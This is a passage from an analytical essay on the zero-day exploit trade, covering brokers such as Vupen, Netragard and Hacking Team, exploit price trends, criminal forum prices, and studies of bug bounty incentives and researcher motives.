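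These grievances explain why someone might refuse to report a flaw for free, but not why she should sell it to an attacker when she could sell it to the Zero Day Initiative or keep it. Netragard answered partly that makers weren't bidding. It offered to sell flaws exclusively to companies that wanted to fix their own products, and said none had ever approached it. An exploit broker who commented on Schneier's essay as "simon" made the same offer and reported the same lack of interest.

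Netragard also argued that the trade did hardly any harm. It cited a Microsoft report that attributed only 0.12 per cent of compromises to zero-days, and pointed out that disclosure also informs criminals, who often exploit a flaw before defenders patch it. The point about slow patching is good. The percentage is less persuasive because such counts consist mostly of ordinary crime, so a government that used a zero-day to spy on forty dissidents would barely change the figure.

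The sellers' best argument is that states can use exploits lawfully, which is a reason to doubt Schneier's assumption that patching a flaw makes everyone safer. Desautels cited an FBI operation that used a Firefox flaw against a child pornography ring. Simon asked whether Schneier would have preferred researchers to disclose the flaws behind Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and so leave the nuclear programme undisturbed. But this argument depends on who the buyer is, and Bekrar admitted that he couldn't guarantee where his exploits ended up. He said Vupen sold only to NATO governments and their partners, under contracts that banned resale, but that an arms seller can't make sure a customer won't pass the weapons on.

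Another of Schneier's commenters suggested that the market might correct itself, because higher pay would lead people to find more flaws, and using those flaws would eventually expose them to the makers. That does happen, but slowly, judging by how long the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's collection stayed secret. Schneier was right that a large secret trade would persist. His forecast that makers would lose interest in security has been less accurate, since phones and browsers are now much harder to break into than they were in 2012.

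### What happened to the sellers people criticised

Vupen attracted more public criticism than any other seller of its time. Chris Soghoian, a privacy activist, called it a "modern-day merchant of death", and Google's security staff called Bekrar an "ethically challenged opportunist" after he taunted the company on Twitter. Bekrar told Forbes that his team didn't work hard to help "multibillion-dollar software companies make their code secure", and that if they wanted to volunteer they would help the homeless.

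Critics could do little to hurt Vupen, whose income came from governments and which Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, had named entrepreneurial company of the year in its field for 2011. The profession also disagreed about whether Vupen had done anything wrong. In *Netragard on Exploit Brokering*, Desautels defended his rival, arguing that a customer who used a Vupen exploit to spread malware would soon destroy the exploit's value. samsclass.info's *Ethics of Zero-Day Sales* found "no legal or moral reason to protest" against Vupen, though it condemned knowing sales to criminals. Threatpost's *VUPEN Launches New Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Zerodium* (2015) reported that Vupen started a second company in July 2015 to buy exploits from outside researchers. Vupen's supply of exploits appears to have grown after the criticism, although rising demand may explain the growth better than the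 free publicity does.

The broker known as the Grugq was penalised by his customers. A South African living in Bangkok, he connected developers with government buyers for a 15 per cent commission. In March 2012, he let Forbes publish his photograph and details of his business, including a recent $250,000 deal for an exploit for Apple's iOS. He expected $1 million in revenue that year. Government buyers reportedly stopped dealing with him after the article appeared.

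Those buyers punished the Grugq for talking, since they could hardly have objected to the sale of exploits they were buying themselves. Soghoian had been urging researchers not to sell to middlemen at all, but the punishment taught other brokers only to be discreet. The developers who sold through the Grugq could take their work to someone else, and there is no sign that they produced less.

Exploit buyers are still expected to be discreet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in July that many American contractors pay for exclusive rights to new exploits, but singled out one firm, IRIS C2, for doing it brazenly. An attendee at a regional conference had complained that people connected with the firm were pestering other attendees to sell their research.

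Netragard's case looks most like the effect of a norm, since a seller gave up a line of business and cited ethics. The company had bought exploits openly. Its *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010) described the scheme, dated it to 1999, and said that Netragard sold only to buyers based in the United States, to keep exploits away from hostile parties. When the leak of July 2015 showed that Hacking Team's customers included Egypt and Ethiopia, Desautels first announced that he had ended the relationship with Hacking Team and tightened his vetting, Threatpost reported. Later that month he closed the programme.

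Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* states that the company had not known about Hacking Team's questionable customers. The leaked emails make that hard to accept in full. Tsyrklevich (2015) found in *Hacking Team* that Netragard had knowingly dealt with the Italian firm through an American proxy. In March 2015, Desautels wrote to Hacking Team that "we do understand who your customers are" and that he was comfortable working with it directly. He may have known only that the customers were governments. But in late 2012, about a year before the two companies began doing business, the research group Citizen Lab had linked Hacking Team's software to the repression of activists in the United Arab Emirates.

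So the withdrawal followed public exposure more closely than it did the first available evidence of abuse. Netragard also said in the notice that it still strongly favoured "ethical" development and sale of zero-days, and would probably revive the programme if governments regulated the market properly. Tsyrklevich writes that Desautels later restarted the programme, while Pindrop and Infosecurity Magazine say he left the trade.

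Even if he left for good, the exploits probably reached buyers by other routes. Vupen launched its new buying company the same week Netragard closed its programme, and one developer who seems to have sold through Netragard was already supplying Hacking Team directly. Hacking Team also survived. Kafka (2018), in *From Hacking Team to hacked team to...?*, reports that its main spyware product turned up in 14 countries at the beginning of 2018, in new versions he traced to the company's own developers.

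### A mass release in 2026

Coordinated disclosure is now the profession's default, but on 27 June 2026 an anonymous researcher called "bikini" published about 15 proof-of-concept exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub under the title "Exploitarium". The collection grew to more than 30 within days and covered widely used free software, including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player. Bikini had warned none of the maintainers. Poireault (2026) interviewed bikini for *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*. Bikini had used coordinated disclosure before but decided against it this time. Bikini thought live exploits would draw more people into the field, because beginners find it dull to install outdated software and study flaws that no longer matter.

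Some of the findings were minor, but SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) reported by 30 June that attackers were exploiting at least two of the flaws. The most serious was in libssh2, a library that other programs use to make secure connections. Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* says that several projects learned of the exploits after publication and then began working on patches. An outside analyst, Ethan Andrews, wrote 44 rules to help companies detect attacks.

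People argued about the release mainly because bikini had skipped the private warning, which suggests that most of the profession still expects one. The usual routes also kept working. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, announced the libssh2 flaw through formal channels and credited a different researcher, Tristan Madani, with reporting it. Thirty exploits are few compared with the thousands of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative alone.

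Enforcement was much weaker because conference committees and employers can't turn away someone they can't identify. The GitHub collection came down, but only after attackers had had time to copy it. LevelBlue (2026) counted the release as the second of its kind within several weeks, after Nightmare-Eclipse, an anonymous campaign against a single vendor. Early publication was still causing trouble in October, when six Linux flaws became public, one of them with a working exploit and no merged fix (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). That alone doesn't show that anyone meant to bypass the maintainers.

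Bikini claimed to have automated the search for flaws with OpenAI's models. If such tools let newcomers do work that used to take years of training, more of the people who find flaws will have no professional standing to lose. This doesn't bear directly on sales. Bikini broke the disclosure norm by publishing the exploits, but publication also kept more than 30 flaws off the grey market, because it made them nearly worthless to the governments and brokers who pay for secrecy.

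### Judging behaviour from public statements

Statements are fairly good evidence of what a speaker expects an audience to accept. Bekrar, Desautels and the Grugq all defended selling exploits to governments, and all claimed to be selective about which governments. They evidently thought that sales to repressive states would be hard to defend in public. Their claims are much weaker evidence of where the exploits went. Netragard advertised a rule of selling only to American buyers while it supplied an Italian company through a proxy, and outsiders learned this only from stolen emails.

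The record also over-represents people who spoke publicly. Forbes noted in 2012 that Northrop Grumman and Raytheon traded in exploits too, but said far less about it than Vupen did. A researcher who turns down a broker's offer usually leaves no public record either. Counting mailing-list posts for and against sales therefore can't show how many people sold exploits.

Choices that cost the speaker money are more informative. Nils accepted $5,000 for a flaw that Miller valued at ten times that, though Nils may have wanted the fame or had no contacts among the other buyers. The Grugq said some developers asked him to sell their exploits only to Europeans, although American customers provided 80 per cent of his revenue. These developers were apparently willing to give up the best-paying customers over a scruple, but they still sold the exploits.

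## What price lists and leaked sales records show

Published prices for exploits have risen sharply. In 2012, Forbes estimated that an exploit for Apple's iPhone software was worth $100,000 to $250,000. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million. Refusals to sell could have contributed to the rise, but so could richer buyers and software that is harder to exploit. Few published prices come from actual sales.

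### Four kinds of price

A completed sale is the best evidence of an exploit's value, because a buyer actually paid the price. Outsiders learn of these sales only when a seller talks, someone leaks the records or a case reaches court, so the known sales may be unusual.

A broker's advertised maximum price is for an ideal exploit, such as one that breaks into the latest iPhone every time without a click from the victim. Advertising a huge figure costs the broker almost nothing and brings publicity and more submissions. The broker can still offer less for what a researcher submits.

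Contest prizes are a poor measure of what exploits are worth, because they depend on what the organiser wants from the event and winners also get publicity. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, lists the prize money at China's Tianfu Cup as $1.88 million in 2021 and about $140,000 in 2023. The value of exploits is very unlikely to have fallen by nine-tenths in those two years.

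An asking price on a criminal forum is only what an anonymous seller hopes to get, and the exploit may not work or even exist.

Offers are easy to mistake for sales. The compilation warns readers about this, but its own list of confirmed sales includes a $95,000 Windows exploit that Hacking Team, the Italian spyware firm, negotiated for but probably never bought. Tsyrklevich found that emails about the deal stopped before testing began, and that the broker kept advertising the exploit even though the sale was supposed to be exclusive.

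Even a completed sale may not have one definite price, because buyers often pay in stages. Under typical terms, the buyer tests the exploit and pays half the price. It pays another quarter after each of the next two months, provided the software's maker hasn't patched the flaw. If the chance of a patch in any month is p, the seller can expect to receive this share of the agreed price:

0.5 + 0.25(1 − p) + 0.25(1 − p)²

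That comes to 96 per cent when p is 5 per cent, and 80 per cent when p is 30 per cent. The arrangement protects the buyer against bad luck and gives the seller a reason not to report the flaw or resell it widely, since either could lead to a patch before the last payment.

### Charlie Miller's two attempts to sell

Miller (2007) described his experience as a seller in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, two years before he helped to launch the "No More Free Bugs" campaign. In the summer of 2005, he found a flaw in a common Linux background program. He had worked for the National Security Agency for five years, and the agency took more than eight months to clear the flaw for release. A friend with government contacts then offered it to several agencies for a 10 per cent commission.

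One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. The offer depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, so he handed over the code for testing. After two weeks without a decision, he posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list. The hash, a short digital fingerprint, would let him prove later that he had the code on that date. He then accepted $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on the version the buyer wanted, and received a cheque in September 2006.

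The other sale failed. Early in 2007, Miller tried to help an acquaintance sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed it was worth $50,000 to the government or $20,000 to a company, but some offers were as low as $5,000. One security company offered $8,000, then agreed to $12,000. Microsoft patched the flaw before they could complete the sale, 24 days after the acquaintance discovered it.

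Miller thought he might have mispriced the Linux exploit by a factor of ten or more. From the few figures he could collect, he concluded that a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer might be anywhere between $5,000 and $250,000. Sellers with so little information will often accept too low a price, and brokers' public price lists later gave them something to bargain with. Part of the rise in prices since 2007 may therefore have come from sellers learning what buyers were already willing to pay.

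His figures also show a large gap between offensive and defensive prices before researchers argued much about the ethics of sales. The Zero Day Initiative and iDefense, which bought for defense, were paying roughly $2,000 to $10,000, while Adriel Desautels put a significant, reliable exploit at $125,000. The extra work of finishing an exploit explains some of the gap, but later disapproval can't, because the gap already existed.

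### What Hacking Team paid

The emails that an intruder stole from Hacking Team in 2015 are better evidence than anything a broker has advertised, because the people writing them were trying to close deals and didn't expect outsiders to read them. According to Tsyrklevich, the company bought several exploits from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who approached it in October 2013. Toropov had reported dozens of flaws to iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative since 2011. His reports fell steeply in late 2013, which Tsyrklevich thinks might be when he began selling in secret. If so, Toropov moved from defensive to offensive buyers just after Vupen and the Grugq drew so much public criticism.

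Toropov sold Hacking Team three exploits for Adobe's Flash, a browser plug-in, at $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. All three sales were non-exclusive, and he charged about three times as much for exclusive rights. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, took only 20 per cent off the price of a Firefox exploit for a buyer who didn't need exclusivity. Toropov probably expected to sell each exploit several times, so the price of one sale understates what he earned from each exploit. Adobe patched the flaw used by the third exploit within a month, and he supplied a replacement for free.

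Listed prices were often negotiable. Hacking Team paid Netragard $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit that Netragard had first priced at $100,000. During testing, Hacking Team found that the exploit failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The specification hadn't promised support for that system, and the developer asked for another $30,000 to add it. Hacking Team doesn't seem to have accepted.

Hacking Team had serious trouble finding exploit suppliers. Many established vendors would sell only directly to governments, and in 2013 the chief executive said the company urgently needed new sources. Rivals advertised their zero-days while Hacking Team had to reassure its customers. The vendors' refusal is the closest thing to a boycott in the leaked records, and it restricted what one buyer could get.

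Established vendors avoided Hacking Team, but the boycott, if it was one, doesn't seem to have forced the company to pay more. In April 2014, it went to a security conference in Singapore to recruit developers directly, hoping to avoid brokers' mark-ups. There it met Eugene Ching, a newcomer to the market, who left his job, founded a company called Qavar and signed a one-year contract worth about $60,000. He also agreed not to work for competitors for three years. He later received a bonus of about $20,000 for a Windows exploit. Digital News Asia's *Hacking Team leaks* quotes a WIRED report that the exploit could have sold for $80,000 on its own, and that Ching apparently had no idea of market rates.

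The vendors' reasons also look more commercial than moral. Vupen sold Hacking Team mostly old exploits, saying that good ones cost about $100,000 and weren't worth selling to Hacking Team's customers for $50,000. Hacking Team believed that Vupen kept a rival spyware firm, Gamma, constantly stocked with zero-days. If that was true, Vupen had no objection to spyware firms as such. Citizen Lab's reports on the abuse of Hacking Team's products barely damaged its relations with suppliers, and the publicity even brought in business.

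### Prices on criminal forums

Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian criminal forum that he calls RuMarket. He spent about six months building a credible false identity before the administrators let him in. He could then see adverts, discussions and prices from July 2010 to April 2017. To reduce the risk of counting frauds, he left out sellers whom the forum had banned or members had reported as cheats.

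Exploits on RuMarket cost between $150 and $8,000, which is about the same as comparable bug bounties or more. Criminals used them to infect large numbers of ordinary users. They could buy exploits singly, bundled with malware, or as part of an "exploit kit", a web server rented for a week or a month. Almost all the exploits used flaws that were already public. In a random sample of 50 posts, Allodi found one advert for a zero-day and no sign that anyone had bought it.

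Prices on RuMarket rose over the period, along with the numbers of participants and exploits on sale, which suggests growing demand rather than a boycott. The sellers were already breaking the law and hiding from the profession, so they had little reason to care more about its disapproval in 2017 than in 2010. RuMarket differed greatly from the trade in iPhone exploits, but it shows that exploit prices can rise without a change in professional norms.

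More recent criminal prices are harder to compare because they come from different forums and cover different products. BetaNews' *Uncovering the market in vulnerability exploits* (2023) reports that listings found by the security company Flashpoint in the first half of that year ranged from $8,000 for a Windows exploit to $30,000 for one against Adobe's online shop software, whose flaw had been public since February 2022. In 2023 or 2024, a seller wanted nearly $2 million for an alleged zero-day in Microsoft Outlook, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded an asking price of $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a system for building websites. The same company's *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) describes an $11,000 exploit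 whose seller didn't name the target. Age explains some of the spread. TrendAI's *Trends and Shifts in the Underground N-Day Exploit Market* notes that criminals pay more for newer exploits and for flaws with no patch.

The Russian security company BI.ZONE examined adverts for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that sellers closed some deals in under six hours. Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the offers, and WordPress, mostly its third-party plug-ins, for 15 per cent. Brokers pay the most for phone exploits, but phones were not among the leading targets. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the adverts that the exploit worked on current versions of the software.

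CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of the flaws on sale never received a public description. That could mean buyers kept real zero-days secret for months, or that many of the exploits were fake.

### Advertised prices since 2012

Zerodium, which Vupen's founder started in 2015, published a price list that November, and Crowdfense published one in 2018. The table compares the highest standing offers for similar targets with the estimates that Forbes printed in 2012. The offers are taken from the compilation, which draws on the brokers' lists and news reports.

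| Target | Forbes estimate, 2012 | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $100,000–250,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $30,000–60,000 | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $80,000–200,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |

The product changed along with the price, since the 2019 phone offers were for attacks that need no click from the victim, which the 2015 entries didn't specify. The prices in the table also come from different companies. Zerodium's first offer for Chrome exploits matched the bottom of the range in Forbes, which is the only reason they appear to have lost value between 2012 and 2015.

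According to the compilation, Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022) found in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* that brokers' advertised prices rose by about 44 per cent a year, a rate at which prices double in less than two years. They also found, again according to the compilation, that sales usually close at 30 to 70 per cent of the advertised maximum. Because this discount varies so much, actual prices could follow a quite different trend from advertised ones. If sellers once got 70 per cent of the maximum and now get 30, actual prices have risen less than half as much as advertised ones.

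In its first price list, Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit, almost exactly what the leaked emails show Hacking Team had paid Netragard for one the year before. Its $500,000 offer for an iPhone exploit was low by comparison. At least four months before Zerodium advertised it, Desautels had told Hacking Team that exclusive rights to one could cost more than $1 million. He was quoting a customer's price, while Zerodium was advertising what it would pay researchers. Even so, iPhone offers probably rose later in part because public lists had been below the prices in private deals.

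The Russian broker Operation Zero had offered up to $200,000 for various exploits before it raised its maximum for a complete attack on an iPhone or Android phone to $20 million in September 2023. According to the compilation, its founder had cut that figure to $2.5 million by August 2025. SecurityWeek reported in March 2025 that the company was offering up to $4 million for an attack on the messaging service Telegram.

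By then Zerodium appeared to have closed. Its website showed only an encryption key, and it had deleted its posts on social media. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed public prices in early 2026, and the lists it used still included the one from Crowdfense's 2024 programme, which had a total budget of $30 million. It also examines archived prices from Nvwa, a defunct Chinese buying programme that paid much less for flaws in edge devices such as firewalls than for exploits against computers and phones.

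### How much of the rise could come from refusals

The price of an iPhone exploit may have risen 28-fold, from $250,000 in 2012 to $7 million in 2024. In the supply and demand model, with a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.3, refusals alone could have caused such a rise only if 81 per cent of suppliers had stopped selling. Offensive buyers would then have got 63 per cent fewer exploits. With a supply elasticity of 7.2, practically every supplier would have had to stop.

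There is no sign of a withdrawal on that scale. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, within the range of 60 to 100 a year since 2021. They could count only detected attacks, but a boycott large enough to explain the prices should still have been visible.

The rise also differed greatly between products. From November 2015 to 2019, Zerodium's top offer tripled for Microsoft Word, quadrupled for the iPhone, rose sixfold for Chrome and rose 25-fold for Android. Better security on Android phones can explain why Android offers rose so much more than Word offers. A general reluctance to sell to attackers can't easily explain it, because that should have affected all four products. A stronger objection to phone exploits, which governments use against journalists and dissidents, would explain the difference between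 phones and Word, but not why Android offers rose so much more than iPhone offers.

In May 2020, Zerodium announced on Twitter that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two or three months because researchers had submitted too many. It expected prices for some iPhone attacks to fall. If researchers had been boycotting Zerodium, it would have had too few exploits. The surplus also suggests that high advertised prices had led researchers to produce more exploits, as expected when supply is fairly elastic.

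Operation Zero's $20 million offer looks like the premium that a shunned buyer would have to pay, but the only well-documented purchase doesn't show that the company paid one. Operation Zero said it sold only to Russian customers, and Western researchers had moral and legal reasons to avoid it. The company, which the United States later sanctioned, acquired eight exploits from an executive at an American defence contractor, as SecurityWeek reported in February 2026. The compilation gives the total payment as $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. This low price doesn't prove that the $20 million offer was empty, because the executive had stolen the exploits and had no development costs to recover, and they may have been worth much less than a complete attack on a phone.

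Mark-ups explain little of the rise. Miller's friend took 10 per cent, the Grugq took 15, and another broker in the compilation charged 15 to 17. Three successive mark-ups of 17 per cent would add only 60 per cent to the price. The table's figures for Zerodium and Crowdfense are the prices they advertised to researchers, so they exclude any mark-up the companies charged their own customers.

Growth in demand is a better explanation. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and is worth whatever the buyer expects to gain from it. A phone now holds far more information about its owner's life than it did in 2012, so access to one is worth more to an intelligence agency. American purchasing practices add to this demand. DeSombre Bernsen finds that they put so much weight on accuracy, trust and stealth that agencies buy too many of the most expensive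 exploits.

None of the rise can be confidently credited to norms, though it could include a modest effect from them. Price lists are too imprecise to reveal even the 23 per cent increase that the model gives when a tenth of suppliers refuse and supply is inelastic. For example, the top of Crowdfense's price range for a single iPhone exploit is 40 per cent above the bottom.

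## What bug bounty data and surveys show about researchers' motives

A norm against selling exploits to offensive buyers can influence only people who want something besides money, such as the respect of colleagues or the sense of having done some good. Bug bounty programmes are a good place to look for these motives because they record who reported each flaw, when, and for how much. But the records include only people who chose, at least for the flaw they reported, a buyer who would fix it.

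### Pay and effort on HackerOne

In *Hacking for good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how many more valid reports bounty hunters submit when pay rises. Ng worked at HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports, to examine how the number a programme received each month varied with the size of its bounties. They allowed for the programme's age and speed of response, the company's industry, revenue and fame, and the number of other programmes starting that month.

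In such comparisons, the outcome may affect the supposed cause. A programme swamped with reports takes longer to deal with them, so slow responses could appear to attract reports. To address this, Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, stand-ins that correlate with the suspect variable but should affect the outcome only through it. For response time, they used the programme's own response time three months earlier. For the number of new programmes, they used the number of data breaches publicised in the United States over the previous nine months, since companies sign up in response to bad news.

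Sridhar and Ng estimate a supply elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. Doubling the bounty is associated with roughly half an extra valid report a month at a programme that typically gets four. They conclude that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience, reputation and altruism.

The estimate is probably too low, as the paper acknowledges. The study had no reliable measure of each bug's severity. Serious bugs earn more but are harder to find, so high bounties can coincide with few bugs found even when the money is attracting effort. The instruments don't correct this problem because neither concerns the size of the bounty.

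A low elasticity also doesn't show that people care little about money. Someone who hunts bugs only for the income but already spends every free hour on it would have an elasticity of almost zero. So would a student who has found every bug she can, and 27 per cent of the researchers on HackerOne were full-time students. A high elasticity is just as ambiguous, because a professional who always moves to the best-paying bounty may still refuse to deal with a spyware firm. Elasticities measure how much researchers' work shifts in response to pay, whereas a norm requires that there be some work people won't do, or will do only for a large premium.

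Alex Stamos, a former chief of security at Facebook, suggested that hackers consider what a flaw would be worth to criminals before they report it. A flaw in a social network yields stolen logins, which sell for little, while a flaw at a bank can give access to bank accounts. Sridhar and Ng found that, other things being equal, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. This fits Stamos's suggestion, but the estimates were not significant at the 5 per cent level, and banks may receive fewer reports because they have better security.

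### Google triples its top reward

Google provided a cleaner test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards there had barely changed since 2013, and those for the least important targets did not change in 2024 either. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Google and had access to its internal records, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted 957 separate bugs from 487 researchers, excluding duplicates and bugs found through grants or special events, which might have distorted the comparison.

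To see whether researchers had become busier for some other reason, Wang and colleagues also looked at two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software. Reports there rose only from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, which could easily be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the average payment in these programmes still rose by 76 per cent. Average payments reflect what researchers happened to find as well as what Google offered. The study uses average payments as its measure of price, so all its elasticities are approximate.

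Wang and colleagues checked the timing by fitting a line to the monthly counts and letting it jump or change slope in July 2024:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of bugs in a month, T is the number of months since July 2024, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The jump is β₁, the change in slope is β₂, and ε is random variation. A change in slope is more realistic than a jump, because a researcher who starts looking harder in July may not find anything until the autumn. For all bugs together, the number jumped by 13 a month and the slope increased by 3.7, but with only six months of data after the change, each result had about a 9 per cent probability of arising by chance. The evidence was stronger for the most critical tier, where both changes were statistically significant.

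The table gives their elasticities. The rounded monthly counts are calculated from their totals. "Tier 0" covers flaws in places where an attack would have global impact, "high merit" is a mark Google's reviewers give to exceptional reports, and "severity" describes how bad the attack is.

| Type of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Elasticity | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
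| All | about 37 | about 50 | 0.206 | 0.088–0.451 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08–0.65 |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 | 0.70–9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20–32.44 |

The figure of 7.24 rests on only about 26 bugs, six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after, so the interval around it is very wide. Dividing one percentage change by another also exaggerates the response when both changes are this large. Tier 0 bugs became ten times as common while the average payment for them rose from $7,417 to $16,626, which corresponds to a constant elasticity of about 2.9. In the model of refusal, a boycott by half the sellers would then reduce quantity by about 6 per cent, rather than 3, so other sellers would still make up most of the loss.

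The effect of higher pay looks smaller when reports are grouped by severity rather than by tier. Reports of severe bugs were hardly more sensitive to pay than reports in general, so the increase seems to have led researchers to choose particular targets and write better reports more than to look for dangerous attacks of every kind.

Google also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products in October 2024, with its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues excluded Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40 per cent of the programme, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. The evidence that higher pay brought in more of the best bugs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it brought in more bugs overall.

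### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues separated bugs found by veterans, who had reported something to the programme before rewards increased, from those found by newcomers, who first did so afterwards. After the increase, veterans found more Tier 0 bugs and more high-merit bugs, but not more bugs overall. Apparently they could have found such bugs earlier but hadn't thought the old rewards worth the effort.

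The number of newcomers hardly changed after rewards rose, and most still never found a genuine bug. But a small group of them found noticeably more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and one exceptional person didn't account for the difference. The data don't show whether this group was more skilled, worked harder because the pay was better, or came from other companies' programmes.

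The results fit Wang and colleagues' distinction between incidental and professional researchers. An incidental researcher comes across a flaw at work or looks for bugs as a hobby. She needs enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but doubling the sum won't make her find twice as many flaws. A professional earns part of her living from finding flaws and decides each month where to look.

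This also explains how the two studies can both be right. Their overall figures are close, since 0.206 is just above Sridhar and Ng's range. The high elasticities come from a small part of the supply, so the average stays low. Suppose that 95 per cent of bugs come from people with an elasticity of 0.1 and 5 per cent from people with an elasticity of 3. The overall elasticity is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 3, or about 0.25. HackerOne's programme managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners cared least about price and the best hackers cared most.

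The small group matters far more than the large one for a norm against offensive sales, because governments don't want the flaws that hobbyists report, and the few people who could supply what governments do want are probably among those who respond most to pay. That is discouraging, though less than it looks. The data only show researchers switching from one defensive buyer to another or starting work when they had been idle, and nobody in the Google study had to overcome a scruple to earn the extra money.

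Movement between programmes also makes it hard to apply the elasticities to a whole market. If a researcher leaves another company's programme for Google's, Google's supply rises but the total doesn't. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Sridhar's 2019 thesis, *Hacking for Good*, which also used HackerOne data, found that new programmes took reports away from existing ones, but his later article with Ng found no significant effect. An estimate for offensive buyers should include some switching, because they could also get more exploits by outbidding the bounties. But a researcher who moves from Google to a broker has to finish the exploit, keep it secret and accept that someone will use it, so higher prices are unlikely to prompt that move as readily as a move from one bounty to another.

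### When thousands of people joined at once

The pandemic increased the number of bounty hunters without any rise in rewards. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced Bug Bounty* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) covers activity on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, between March and May of each year from 2017 to 2021. In spring 2020, when many people lost their jobs or were sent home on leave, the number of active researchers was 72 per cent higher than in the previous spring, and submissions rose by 151 per cent, from 21,157 to 53,098.

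Companies paid for only 23 per cent more distinct flaws, about the same increase as the year before. Most of the extra reports duplicated someone else's, and a duplicate normally earns points towards a ranking but no money. The chance of payment for a valid report fell from 36 per cent in spring 2019 to 16 per cent a year later, and the expected reward fell by two-thirds, to $122.

The most natural explanation for the influx in spring 2020 is that the newcomers had lost other income. By spring 2021, when companies were hiring again, they were making 89 per cent fewer submissions, a steeper drop than the 43 to 62 per cent seen in earlier groups' second year. This supports the explanation, but discouragement could have had the same effect, since so many of the newcomers' reports had earned them nothing.

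Money was not the only motive even then. Submissions also surged in programmes that award only points, although a valid report's chance of earning any fell by 70 per cent. Points help researchers get invited to private programmes with cash rewards, so some may have been hoping to earn money later, while others were presumably practising or bored.

The episode also shows that inexperienced people can contribute little at short notice. Across 2020, only 7 per cent of valid reports from that year's newcomers were the first to describe the flaw and so earned a reward, compared with 48 per cent for researchers who had joined in 2017. That spring, Bugcrowd's public programmes, the only ones open to most newcomers, received more than three times as many valid reports as a year earlier but paid for only 1,145 flaws, up from 1,109.

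Zrahia and colleagues blame a shortage of programmes. They calculate that researchers would have found more than twice as many different flaws if enough companies had joined to keep the chance of payment at its usual level. That seems plausible for ordinary websites, because there are always more to test. More programmes would not help a buyer who needs a way into one particular phone. If experienced exploit developers refused to work for that buyer, a crowd of beginners probably couldn't replace them within a few months, whatever their motives.

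### What bounty hunters say they want

In *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that influenced their bounty work, which produced 54 factors. Another 159 then rated each factor for importance, and 24 took part in interviews.

Akgul and colleagues converted the ratings into weights. The weights for the ten benefits of bug hunting add up to one, and any two of them give the probability that a hunter will rate one benefit above the other:

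p(j above k) = πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ)

Money ranked highest among bug bounty hunters' motives, with a weight of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170, enjoyment at 0.140 and protection from legal action at 0.118. Altruism, meaning the wish to make other people safer, had a weight of 0.062, and reputation 0.048. These weights imply that a hunter has about a 53 per cent chance of rating money above learning, a 75 per cent chance of rating it above altruism and an 80 per cent chance of rating it above reputation.

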